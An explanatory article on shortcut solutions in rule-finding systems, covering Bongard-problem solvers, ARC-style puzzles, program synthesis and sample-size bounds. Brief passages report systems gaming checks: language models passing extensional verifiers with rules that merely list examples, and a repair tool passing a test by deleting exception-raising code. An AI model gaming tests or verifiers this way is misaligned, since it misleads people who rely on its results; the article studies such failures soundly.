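# Right answers for the wrong reasons: shortcut solutions in rule-finding systems and how to detect them

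## What does it mean to be right for the wrong reasons?

A rule-finding system is a program or model that takes a few solved examples and produces a rule meant to explain them and cover new cases. Some systems search a formal language for an expression that fits the examples, while others are neural networks or language models. Sometimes the rule gives every answer the task's designer wanted but depends on something the designer did not mean to matter, such as a shape's position in a picture or the number that stands for a colour. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. The intended rule is the one the designer had in mind.

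One example is enough to produce the problem. Suppose a system receives the input 2 with the output 4 and must find the function behind the pair. It may return x + x, x × x, or the instruction "if the input is 2, return 4". All three fit, and only new inputs can distinguish them. At 3, doubling gives 6, squaring gives 9 and the instruction gives nothing. An input of 0 is less useful because doubling and squaring both give 0.

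More examples rule out some wrong rules, but not all of them. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 9). The second pair rules out doubling, but not a program that lists the answers: if the input is 2, return 4; if it is 3, return 9. A programmer can write such a list for any finite set of examples. Formulas other than squaring also fit. For any k, x² + k(x − 2)(x − 3) returns 4 at the input 2 and 9 at the input 3, but 16 + 2k at the input 4. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) makes the general point that infinitely many programs agree with any finite set of examples and diverge on unseen data.

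### Four kinds of task

The number puzzle belongs to programming by example, where a user supplies inputs with their outputs and software writes the program. A spreadsheet user may know how a column of names should look but not be able to write the code for it. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers such a program from very few examples. In *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, a set of MIT course notes, Solar-Lezama (2018) gives the example factorial(6) = 720, which "multiply by 120" also satisfies. Solar-Lezama splits the job into finding a program that matches the examples and knowing whether it is the one the user wanted. A shortcut rule matches the examples but is not the program the user wanted.

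Bongard problems replace the numbers with pictures. Mikhail Bongard, an early researcher in pattern recognition, devised a hundred of them as a challenge for machine vision. Each has six black-and-white drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver must state what separates the two sides. In an easy one, the figures on the left are outlines and those on the right are solid. Other problems contrast large with small, or three with four. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018) stress in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* that Bongard chose his examples deliberately rather than at random. He varied shapes and numbers to exclude narrower readings, so a solver has to work out what he was trying to convey.

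Grid puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, show a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. The same transformation turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver must find it and apply it to a new test grid. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, the transformation removes the top and bottom objects and leaves everything between them. People see the grids in colour, while language models usually receive a table of digits from 0 to 9, one per colour. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that this difference matters a good deal.

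The last kind of task comes from inductive logic programming, the search for logical rules that explain labelled facts. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two trains. Train0 has a red car and is labelled eastbound, and train1 has a blue car and is labelled westbound. The system receives the labels and the facts about the cars. It must write a rule that, combined with the facts about the cars, implies "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound one. Both "a train is eastbound if it has a red car" and the bare statement "train0 is eastbound" meet this requirement.

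### What a rule covers and what it refers to

If there are two trains and only train0 has a red car, the rules "has a red car" and "is train0" apply to the same train. They have the same extension, meaning the set of cases to which a rule applies, on the listed cases. But they differ in content, since one refers to a colour and the other to a name. Philosophers of language draw the same distinction with "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to the same animals but express different concepts.

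Two solutions that agree on the given examples may still differ on new ones, and the choice between them matters only if they do. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) describes a system that searches for a formula that turns 2 into 4, 3 into 9 and 4 into 16, and treats x × (x × 1) as no worse than x × x. These formulas agree on every number, so either will do. In the easy Bongard problem, Depeweg and colleagues regard "there are outline figures on the left" and "there are solid figures on the right" as equivalent solutions, and for those twelve drawings they are. But a thirteenth drawing with one outline figure and one solid figure would fit both descriptions and so belong to both sides.

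A verifier is an automatic checker that accepts, rejects or scores a rule. It can easily perform an extensional check, which runs the rule on the listed cases and compares the labels. A good reason to build verifiers this way is that a correct logical rule has many equivalent wordings, as Helff and colleagues point out, and a checker that compared text would reject most of them. However, an extensional check also accepts "train0 is eastbound", which only restates the label of a listed case.

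### Performance and competence

Test scores have the same weakness. Following a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965, cognitive scientists separate performance, the score a system gets on a test, from competence, the general ability that the test's designers want to measure. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the gap with one student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails from nerves.

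A language model can do badly on a test of an ability it has. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank that tested English grammar in two ways. One was to ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so asking the question had hidden part of the model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single test, passed or failed, does not establish whether a model has a capacity.

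A rule-finding system can get the rule wrong, the answer wrong, both or neither, which gives four main outcomes. Beger and colleagues found all four on the ConceptARC puzzles. They asked three 2025 models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) to state a rule in words and produce the output grid, then judged by hand whether each rule matched the one the puzzle's designers intended. They also had rules that people had written for the same puzzles.

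| Rule | Answer on the test grid | Case | What the answer alone suggests about competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Right | A person outputs the colour in the middle of the row | A fair estimate |
| Shortcut | Right | On the same puzzle, Claude takes the least frequent colour codes and returns the second smallest | Too high an estimate |
| Shortcut | Wrong | Gemini removes the two smallest shapes, with colour codes to break ties, where the intended rule removes the top and bottom ones | A fair estimate, though the rule did fit the demonstrations |
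| Intended | Wrong | Models that receive the puzzles as images state the intended rule and return a faulty grid | Too low an estimate |

Claude's rule seems bizarre, but it can give the right answer. In a row of three cells coded 3, 5, 8, each code occurs once, and the second smallest, 5, is also in the middle. If the row is rearranged as 8, 3, 5, the middle cell is 3, but Claude's rule still returns 5. When o3 worked from text with programming tools, about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule other than the intended one. This evidence relies on what the models wrote about their own solutions, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined.

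### Shortcuts, errors and lucky guesses

Unlike a plain error, a shortcut rule fits the demonstrations. On the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, o3 proposed deleting every object of the smallest size. That rule was a plain error. It failed on some of the demonstrations, so anyone could refute it without a new case.

A lucky guess is a right answer reached without any method that would produce the next one. On a test with eight options, random choice scores 12.5% on average, and the correct answers fall on different items each time. A shortcut rule, however, can keep working as long as the coincidence it depends on holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped many such failures under one name, gives a toy example in which a small network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the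 top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned their positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller.

Reliability alone is therefore not enough to distinguish an ability from a shortcut. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition from Harding and Sharadin, who say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries". They also require that the success not be a coincidence, which is meant to exclude memorisation and gaming of the test. The star-and-moon network is reliable on inputs like those it was trained on, but it fails this second requirement.

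Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more narrowly than many later researchers do. For them, a shortcut is a rule that passes a test drawn from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. A rule that fits the training data but fails even the same-source test is overfitting. "If the input is 2, return 4" would count as overfitting. Three demonstrations and a single test grid seldom provide enough data to distinguish shortcuts from overfitting, so a wider definition is more practical. In this wider sense, a shortcut rule fits the given examples, and often the test, by using features the designer did not mean to matter.

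### Wrong by whose standard?

A reason is "wrong" here if it differs from the one the designer intended, which is a weaker criticism than the word suggests. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". They also describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by seeing subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Smell was a good rule for getting through the maze, and the mistake was to conclude that the rats could see the differences in colour.

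So an unintended rule can be valid. Beger and colleagues label such rules "correct-unintended" and do not consider them incorrect. They think reasoning unlike a human's is desirable in some work, such as searching for patterns in protein sequences. Millière and Rathkopf go further and call the habit of dismissing any strategy that differs from the human one "mechanistic chauvinism". They judge a strategy by how far it extends to new cases. For example, a model that adds by looking up memorised sums in a giant table is not competent at addition, because it fails on any sum not in the table, but a model with a general algorithm may well be competent, however alien the algorithm.

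That seems the better standard for judging a rule, but intention still matters because somebody has to say which new cases the rule ought to cover. Claude's colour-code rule fails if the colours are assigned different digits, a change that should make no difference because the designers chose the digits arbitrarily. A solver that receives only digits cannot learn this from the demonstrations. People might take the same shortcuts if they too had to work from tables of digits. Beger and colleagues raise this objection and admit that nobody has tested it. They reply that they are questioning whether a high score on these tables shows humanlike abstraction, and that reply holds whatever people would do with the digits.

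### Three harms

Shortcut rules matter in practice because they lead to failure on new cases, misleading explanations and inflated test scores.

The most familiar problem with being right for the wrong reasons is failure on new cases. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. They also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues point out that if a test requires a program to raise no exception (an error signal that interrupts the program), a software repair tool can pass the test by deleting the code that raises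 the exception. The underlying fault may well remain.

A shortcut rule fails as an explanation even if it is never applied to a new case, because someone who asks for a rule often wants to know what determines the labels. Helff and colleagues imagine alien plants, of which those with purple leaves are toxic. A system that answers "plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe" tells its user nothing about leaves, but a reader can easily see that it has only listed the examples. This was harder to see in the train tasks, where OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes listed the examples in a rule that looked like a general law. The rule made a train eastbound if it had any of several cars, each identified by name.

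A flaw in a test's answer options can be enough to inflate scores and mislead whoever relies on them. Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, describes such a flaw in RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three array of figures with one missing and offers eight candidates to fill the gap. The designers made each of the seven wrong candidates by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large black pentagon, the wrong candidates might include a large white pentagon, a small black pentagon and a large black square. Most candidates therefore share any given attribute with the right answer, so choosing the most common size, colour and shape gives the answer without any use of the array. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the eight candidates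 alone, and it scored about 90%, while college students who had the whole puzzle scored about 84%. When Hu and colleagues generated the wrong candidates in a more balanced way, some of the methods that had done well on RAVEN did much worse.

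## How can a rule exploit image processing and thresholds?

A program that solves Bongard problems from images must first turn the drawings into figures, measurements and categories. Its rule can refer only to these, so an accidental result of the preprocessing can separate the two sides as well as the intended concept does. Depeweg and colleagues' 2018 solver shows how this happens, because its rules are readable and the researchers published the most probable ones for every problem they tried.

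### From pixels to a rule

The solver begins with connected-component labelling, a standard routine that treats each patch of touching black pixels as one object, or "figure". It then measures each figure's position, size, orientation, blackness and number of corners, and several aspects of its shape. Convexity, for example, is the figure's area divided by the area of its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take around it, so a disc scores 1 and a star scores less. Other routines detect circles, triangles and rectangles, find holes, and check whether one figure lies inside another.

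The next step turns measurements into yes-or-no properties, called predicates. Many of these need a threshold, a cut-off between yes and no. To decide which figures are small, the solver pools the figures from all twelve images and looks for the split in size that makes the two groups differ most. It accepts the split only if the difference is large enough for a person to notice. To decide whether figures are aligned, it computes the angles between their centres and checks that they differ by no more than a preset amount.

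A grammar sets out how to combine these properties into rules. In problem #27, the images on the left have more solid figures and those on the right have more outline figures. One rule for it is:

`RIGHT: >(OUTLINE(FIGURES), SOLID(FIGURES))`

FIGURES collects all the figures in an image, OUTLINE keeps only the outline figures, SOLID keeps only the solid ones, and > compares the two counts. The rule means that every image on the right, and none on the left, has more outline figures than solid ones. An image with three outline triangles and one solid circle satisfies the condition.

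The grammar allows infinitely many rules, and the solver ranks them with Bayes' rule:

P(rule | images) ∝ P(images | rule) × P(rule)

The last factor, the prior, favours short rules and rules that reuse the same parts. The factor before it is an extensional check, equal to 1 if the rule is true of all six images on its own side and of none on the other, and 0 otherwise. A rule also scores 0 on this check if it has no definite truth value for some image, as when it compares the positions of triangles and circles and there are no triangles. The same happens if it mentions something, such as circles, that never appears in the problem. Depeweg and colleagues reason that Bongard would have drawn circles if they mattered.

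The solver cannot try every rule, so it samples them with Metropolis-Hastings. It starts from one rule, replaces a random part, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how the two scores compare. Over a long run, it should visit each rule in proportion to the rule's probability. Depeweg and colleagues collected about 300,000 samples for most problems and discarded every rule that failed on any image. They estimated each rule's probability from its share of the samples.

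### Thirty-five out of thirty-nine

Depeweg and colleagues tried 39 of Bongard's 100 problems. They left out problems that needed advanced image processing, such as recognising partly hidden figures, or outside knowledge, such as the letters of the alphabet. They also left out problems whose solutions the grammar could not express. All three researchers agreed that the solver found reasonable solutions to 35 of the 39. In the other four, an unintended rule was at least as probable as the intended one.

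Mitchell describes the 35 as the problems for which the solver found "compatible rules", but it found rules that fitted all twelve images in all 39 problems. An extensional check would therefore have given a perfect score, and the four doubtful cases were found only because people read the rules. The journal version, *Solving Bongard Problems With a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints* (Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel, 2024), also gives the count of 35, but its abstract more cautiously reports "reasonable agreement" with Bongard's solutions, where the preprint had "good agreement".

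The table compares the leading unintended rule in each of the four cases with the rule closest to Bongard's solution for the same side.

| Problem | Bongard's solution | Unintended rule | Share of samples: unintended | Share of samples: closest to Bongard's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #27, right side | More outline figures than solid ones | More outline figures than circles | 21% | 2% |
| #48, left side | Solid figures above outline figures | Holes in small figures are lower than on the right side | 10% | 10% |
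| #49, right side | Points are denser outside the large outline than inside it | Distances between figures vary less than on the left side | 40% | 2% |
| #66, left side | Unconnected circles lie on a horizontal line | Heights of all figures vary less than on the right side | 24% | 23% |

### Merged circles and a rule just over the line

Each image in #66 contains some circles that touch and some that do not. Connected-component labelling merges the touching circles into one object, and the solver uses the average position of its pixels as the object's position. In the left-hand images, the unconnected circles lie on a horizontal line, and the merged object happens to be close enough to their height that a rule about all figures holds. Depeweg and colleagues call this a reasonable solution "for the wrong reasons".

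The rule that refers only to circles also depends on the merging. Bongard's solution is about unconnected circles, and the solver's word "circles" means the same thing only because touching circles, once merged, no longer count as circles. On the right, where the unconnected circles lie on a vertical line, the solver found the matching rule about circles but not the one about all figures. The two rules are equally short, so the second would have appeared about as often in the samples if it had fitted. The coincidence evidently held for heights but not for horizontal positions.

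In #48, the solid figures are above the outline figures on the left and below them on the right. Outline figures have holes, and the unintended rule requires the holes in small figures to be lower in the left images than in the right ones, without comparing outline figures to solid ones. This is related to the intended concept because a figure with something above it tends to be low in the picture. But the rule could fail on a new left image with every figure near the top, even if the solid figures were still above the outline ones.

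Depeweg and colleagues explain that this rule exploits "the brittleness of the visual preprocessing" and only just passes one of their preset thresholds. They don't say which, but the size threshold for "small" is a likely candidate. Without that word, the rule would be shorter and so more probable, yet the shorter version is not among the top five. It presumably fails on at least one image, perhaps because a larger outline figure is at the wrong height. If so, the rule works only because the size threshold excludes that figure.

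Some invented figures make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose that a solver calls three dots aligned if they deviate from a straight line by less than 5 pixels, and that a problem has these deviations:

| Side | Deviations in the six images (pixels) | "The dots are aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4.6, 4.7, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 4.9 | True of all six |
| Right | 5.1, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.4 | False of all six |

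The rule "the dots on the left are aligned" passes the extensional check because the image-processing code sets the cut-off for alignment at 5 pixels. With a cut-off of 4.5 or 5.5, the rule would no longer separate the sides. A person couldn't see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1 pixels, so all twelve images would look equally straight or equally crooked to them. The wording of the rule doesn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't mention the cut-off.

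Requiring a noticeable gap between the classes, as Depeweg and colleagues do for "small" and "large", does not rule this out, because the minimum gap is itself a threshold that a rule can narrowly meet.

A cut-off can separate the two sides by chance. If a measurement is unrelated to the concept, every group of six images from the twelve is equally likely to have the lowest values. There are 924 such groups, and two of them, the six left images and the six right images, give a perfect separation. The chance that some cut-off works is therefore 2 in 924, or 1 in 462. The solver's grammar can apply ten measured attributes to figures, circles, holes, small figures and many other sets. Although these measurements are not independent, a search through hundreds of them has a good chance of finding an accidental separation.

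### Unintended but arguably valid

Depeweg and colleagues suggest that the unintended rules in #27 and #49 may be as valid as Bongard's. Neither rule depends on a fault in the image processing. In #27, the solver favored "more outline figures than circles" because the grammar expresses "circles" in one term but needs two for "solid figures". The prior therefore makes the unintended rule ten times as probable as the intended one, which is about the ratio found in the samples.

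The two rules are equally valid for the twelve images, but not necessarily for new ones. An image with three outline circles and one solid triangle has more outline figures than solid ones, so it belongs on the right by Bongard's rule. But it doesn't have more outline figures than circles, as the other rule requires, because there are three of each. In #49, the unintended rule is about how evenly the figures are spaced, regardless of whether they are inside or outside the large outline. Swapping the dense and sparse groups of points would change the answer under Bongard's rule but leave the distances between the points much the same. Bongard's rules therefore seem better for new images in both cases, at least if the aim is to learn what Bongard meant.

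Unintended rules also appear in problems that Depeweg and colleagues count as solved. In #53, the figure inside has fewer corners than the one around it, and the solver's most probable rule for the left side captures this, with 8% of the samples. The fifth most probable rule, with 3%, is that the filled hulls of the inner figures are further to the right in the left images than in the right ones. The simpler rule about the position of the inner figures themselves is not in the top five, although the prior favours it. The fifth rule's ability to separate the two sides may therefore depend on the small shift in a figure's centre when the solver replaces the figure with its filled hull.

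### A decision tree on the same images

Depeweg and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one measurement with a cut-off. The learning algorithm chooses each cut-off to leave the resulting groups as unmixed as possible. They gave it standard measurements such as position, area and perimeter.

On #2, which contrasts large figures with small ones, the tree separated the sides by perimeter. This is close to the intended rule, but a figure with a longer perimeter can have a smaller area. A 10 by 10 square has a perimeter of 40, while a 1 by 25 strip has a perimeter of 52 and only a quarter of the area.

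On #71, the tree separated all twelve images without learning the concept. Each image on the left has a figure inside a second figure, which is itself inside a third, and no image on the right does. None of the measurements captures this nesting. The tree instead used a series of cut-offs that exploited small, incidental differences in perimeter. The usual remedy for such overfitting is cross-validation, which tests a rule on examples held back from training, but it works poorly here because Bongard chose each example to rule something out.

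The full solver did better on the left side of #71. Its most probable rule was that some figure is inside a figure that is inside another, which is Bongard's solution. The grammar can express nesting, and the prior favours the short rule that does so. On the right side, Bongard's solution is the absence of double nesting, but the grammar has no word for "not". The solver's best rule there was that exactly one figure both contains another and is far enough to the left. This rule made up less than 1% of the samples but fitted all twelve images.

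### Inputs with the irrelevant facts left out

RF4, an earlier system that Saito and Nakano built in the 1990s, had little opportunity to make such mistakes because it never processed images. People described the drawings in Bongard's problems as logical formulas, and RF4 searched for a rule that separated the formulas. It solved 41 of the problems, taking a few seconds for each.

In *Phaeaco*, Foundalis (2006) objects that whoever writes the formulas must already know the solution. One of the images in #85 shows a triangle, but the solution is about the number of lines. Describing the image as a triangle would hide the solution, while describing it as three lines would give it away. Foundalis argues that a complete description, with every length, angle and coordinate, would be too long for RF4 to handle.

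Depeweg and colleagues presume that Saito and Nakano left out the many true but irrelevant facts about each drawing. Shortcut rules depend on such facts. A rule can't exploit a small difference in perimeter, for example, unless the input includes exact perimeters. RF4's users had therefore already done part of the work of deciding what mattered, so the scores of 41 and 35 are not comparable.

Two other early programs did start from pixels. In the 1970s, Maksimov, a student of Bongard's, wrote a program that transformed and measured images until some property separated the two sides. It grouped measurements using a preset cut-off that Maksimov had found by experiment. Maksimov tested it on 48 specially designed problems, not on Bongard's. Foundalis complains that many of them suited the machine better than people, with solutions such as the length of a convex hull's outline. The intended rule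 in such a set can be one that would look like a shortcut elsewhere.

The other program, Foundalis's own Phaeaco, can reliably solve about ten of Bongard's problems. It compares measurements statistically and accepts a difference only if the ranges on the two sides do not overlap. In one run on problem #2, the large figures had areas of 1,348 to 2,570 pixels and the small ones 104 to 244, so the difference was obvious.

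Foundalis also considers a harder case, with six copies of one figure on the left and six copies of a very slightly larger one on the right. With no variation within each side, Phaeaco would at once report a difference in size that people could hardly see. Foundalis replies that this does not happen in practice, because Phaeaco's image processing has some randomness and would not measure exactly the same area six times. This reply is only partly convincing, because although the randomness stops Phaeaco from taking the quick route for measurements with no variation, the two sides' ranges of measured areas still will not overlap if the random errors are smaller than the difference in size.

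### Thresholds that the examples set

A more recent solver fits its thresholds to the examples. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that can process images, propose rules in words and write short programs to test them. The model leaves some numbers in a program open. For #11, which contrasts elongated figures with compact ones, a program can measure how close each figure is to a circle, but the right cut-off is hard to guess. An optimisation routine therefore tries 15 values and keeps the one that labels the most example images correctly. The solver accepts a program that labels at least 90% of them correctly.

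This saves the researchers from choosing a cut-off in advance, but it also lets a program place one in any gap between the two sides, including an accidental one. Langenfeld and colleagues tested their programs on images held back from the fitting. Even when the researchers supplied the intended rule in words, the programs labelled only 82% of these images correctly. The figure rose to 86.5% when the language model could judge the images directly if no program fitted well enough. One advantage of programs is that anyone can inspect the cut-off in the code.

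Other designs give up some of this transparency. The system in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) uses a neural network to identify the objects and properties in the images, then searches a grammar for the most probable of the programs that best separate the examples. The program is readable, but a property such as "elongated" may depend on a boundary inside the network that nobody has written down.

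### Who decides what is reasonable?

A program can check whether a rule fits twelve images, but Depeweg and colleagues point out that somebody has to judge whether the rule is a reasonable solution. Some of their own verdicts are generous. Bongard problem #6 contrasts triangles with quadrangles. The solver has no word for "quadrangle" and found that the figures on the right have more corners, which would also be true of pentagons. In #47, which shows a triangle inside a circle on the left, the solver found that some figure contains a triangle and that something is inside a circle, but it could not combine the two. The researchers accepted both solutions. They published their results for all 39 problems because they expected some readers to disagree.

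The newer study shows how much such disagreement can matter. Langenfeld and colleagues had two people rate a rule for each of the 100 problems, and counted a rule as correct only if both accepted it. The raters both accepted 52 rules and disagreed on another ten. The published score is 51 because it leaves out problem #1 to match the data on people, who solved 47 on average. The solver's lead of four problems is smaller than the number of disputed rules, which is ten.

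Raters can agree to accept a rule that is not the intended one. For #49, both raters accepted "exactly 3 small circles grouped closely together inside a larger shape". This rule adds a number that is not in Bongard's solution and omits the comparison with the points outside. A new image with four tightly grouped points inside the outline and a few scattered ones outside would fit Bongard's rule but not this one.

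Foundalis has a further objection to counting solved problems. A program that stored Bongard's 100 solutions and printed the one that matched the problem's number would get a perfect score without ever looking at an image. Foundalis therefore proposes considering how much of the work a system does without human help. Depeweg and colleagues likewise think that judging a solver fairly requires knowing how it works internally.

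## Why do the examples not settle which rule is intended?

Suppose a task has ten possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to fill in the answers. Each solved example rules out half of the remaining ways, so after nine examples two are left, and they disagree about the tenth input. Nothing in the nine examples favours one over the other. A puzzle with three demonstrations and an enormous number of possible grids leaves far more possibilities open. A system that goes beyond its examples must therefore prefer some rules to others before it sees any examples, or leave some rules out of its hypothesis space, the set of all rules it can express.

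In a string-editing task from *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), the single example turns "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" into "wor". The intended rule keeps everything before the first capital letter, but a rule that keeps the first three characters also fits. To choose between its candidate programs, the system used a language model to predict the output for a new string beginning "htvpA", and kept only the programs whose output matched. The model predicted "htv" instead of "htvp", so the system discarded the right program and kept the wrong one. Knowledge of the world is little help with meaningless strings, so asking the user would have been better.

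### Simple in which language?

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a famous reason to doubt that preferring the simplest rule settles much. *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* introduced the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If every emerald examined before t was green, every one was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but the first predicts that the remaining emeralds are green and the second that they are blue. All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour, if the ones people examined before t happened to be green and the rest were blue.

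"Grue" looks artificial because its definition in terms of "green" and "blue" mentions a time. Goodman also defined "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". In that person's language, the definition of "green" mentions a time, and "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter rule.

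Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Another answer is that "green" is tied to the rest of science, such as the wavelengths of light, and a speaker of the grue language would have to rewrite that science too. This is a good answer for emeralds, but it helps less with a puzzle, which is a small artificial world with very little science in it.

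In a rule-finding system, the designer's choice of language favors some rules over others, as entrenchment does. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, points out that this choice creates a strong bias. The Bongard solver's preference for "circles" over "solid figures" came from its language. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program for a rule by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. That amount hardly matters with a lot of data, but with three demonstrations it can easily exceed the difference in length between the intended rule and a shortcut.

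### How many examples would be enough?

If the examples are independent random draws, there is a standard answer. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and m of them with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the hypothesis space H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all m examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance down to δ, it is enough to have

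m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

For a million rules, with ε and δ both set to 0.05, the bound is 20 × (ln 1,000,000 + ln 20), or just over 336, so 337 examples are enough. With that many, there is at least a 95% chance that every rule that fits them is right on at least 95% of new cases. With only three random examples, a rule that is wrong on one case in twenty has an 86% chance of fitting them all. A million times as many rules would require only about 276 more examples.

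The guarantee covers only new cases drawn in the same way as the old ones. In the toy example of stars and moons, a rule about position makes no errors on images with the training layout, so a million more such images would not eliminate it. The formula protects against rules that fit a small sample by luck, but not against a shortcut that works on every case from the same source.

In *SynGuar*, Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021) used this bound, which they credit to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues, to determine when a programming-by-example system can stop requesting examples. The language they used contains infinitely many programs, so the formula gives no useful number at first. Their method therefore counts the programs that still fit after each example. Once few enough remain, it applies the formula to them to calculate how many fresh examples to request.

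In one of their tasks, the program must put commas between the first four words of a text. The number of programs that still fitted, or more exactly an upper limit on it, fell quickly:

| Examples seen | Programs that still fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 3 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 12 | 18 |

After two examples, the system treated the first two characters of the text as the first word, because the first word was two characters long in both. It was still choosing a wrong program after nine examples. When 18 programs remained, the researchers needed 137 fresh examples, or 149 in all, according to the formula with ε at 5% and δ at 2%. If they had applied the formula after the first example, the number would have been 2,018.

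On 16 text-editing tasks, the method used about 197 examples on average, and 94% of runs ended with a program equivalent to the target. With four random examples, the same system found the target in only 34% of runs, so a few random examples are often too few, even for simple text editing. On 59 tasks from a synthesis competition, a second system used 357 examples on average and was right in every run on 53 tasks, compared with 36 tasks when it used the competition's own examples. Wang and colleagues generated their inputs by stringing characters together at random or by randomly altering the competition's inputs, and the guarantee holds only for text of that sort, not for real data such as a column of addresses.

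### Richer languages, more accidents

The more a language can express, the more examples it takes to eliminate rules that fit by accident. For one of the competition tasks, Wang and colleagues calculated that 213 examples were enough if the program had no if-then-else conditions. Allowing one condition raised the number to about 1,300, and allowing two raised it to about 2,400.

*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) studies the same effect in tools that look for loop invariants, which are conditions on a program's variables that stay true on every pass through a loop. Unlike a puzzle solver, these tools have a complete specification to check against. The tool proposes a condition that fits the examples so far, and a checker either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, which is added to the examples for the next round. An accidental fit therefore leads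 to an extra round instead of a wrong answer.

The researchers ran five tools on 180 problems with six grammars, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. The poorest grammar allowed only equalities, and the richest allowed arbitrary integer arithmetic. As the grammars became richer, every tool failed on some problems it had solved with a poorer one. For example, CVC4 failed on 21 such problems when the grammar gained multiplication by a constant.

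Part of the trouble is that a larger space takes longer to search. To separate this from overfitting, Padhi and colleagues counted the rounds in one tool, LoopInvGen. A richer grammar made it slower in 65% of the comparisons. In 67% of these slower runs, the number of rounds did not change, which suggests that the search itself took longer. In another 27%, the number of rounds rose, which suggests that the tool proposed more rules that fitted by accident. On one problem, the tool took 19 rounds with a poor grammar and 88 with the richest, and its proposals included odd conditions such as x²y > 1.

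Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of expressions in a grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. Adding expressions to the grammar can never reduce this number. They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem that, for any number m, if a grammar can express enough different functions, there is a solvable problem for every learner for which m examples are too few. If the grammar can express every function, some problem requires an example for every possible input, as the ten yes-or-no answers did.

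Both tested remedies use small grammars. One runs several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and accepts the first solution found. With this approach, failures tended to decrease as the richest available grammar grew. The other interleaves the grammars within a single search, broadly from the smallest sets of expressions to the largest. With this change, LoopInvGen solved 117 problems from a 2018 competition in 429 seconds, while the competition's winner solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

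These results apply only in part to puzzles. Padhi and colleagues note that their definition of overfitting does not apply to programming by example, where the examples are the whole specification and any program that fits them satisfies it. But a puzzle solver is worse off, since no checker will give it a counterexample. Padhi and colleagues do cite work by Inala and Singh in which searching small languages first greatly reduced the number of examples a system needed to generalise well.

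### The case for short rules

Searching small languages first is close to preferring short rules, the most familiar preference, and the sample bound gives a reason for that preference. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are a thousand possible rules of three symbols and ten billion of ten symbols. With ε and δ at 0.05, about 200 random examples are enough for the short rules and about 520 for the long ones. A short rule that fits is therefore less likely to fit by accident. However, this argument requires only that the favoured rules be few and chosen before anyone sees the examples, so it would work equally well for rules that are short in the language of grue.

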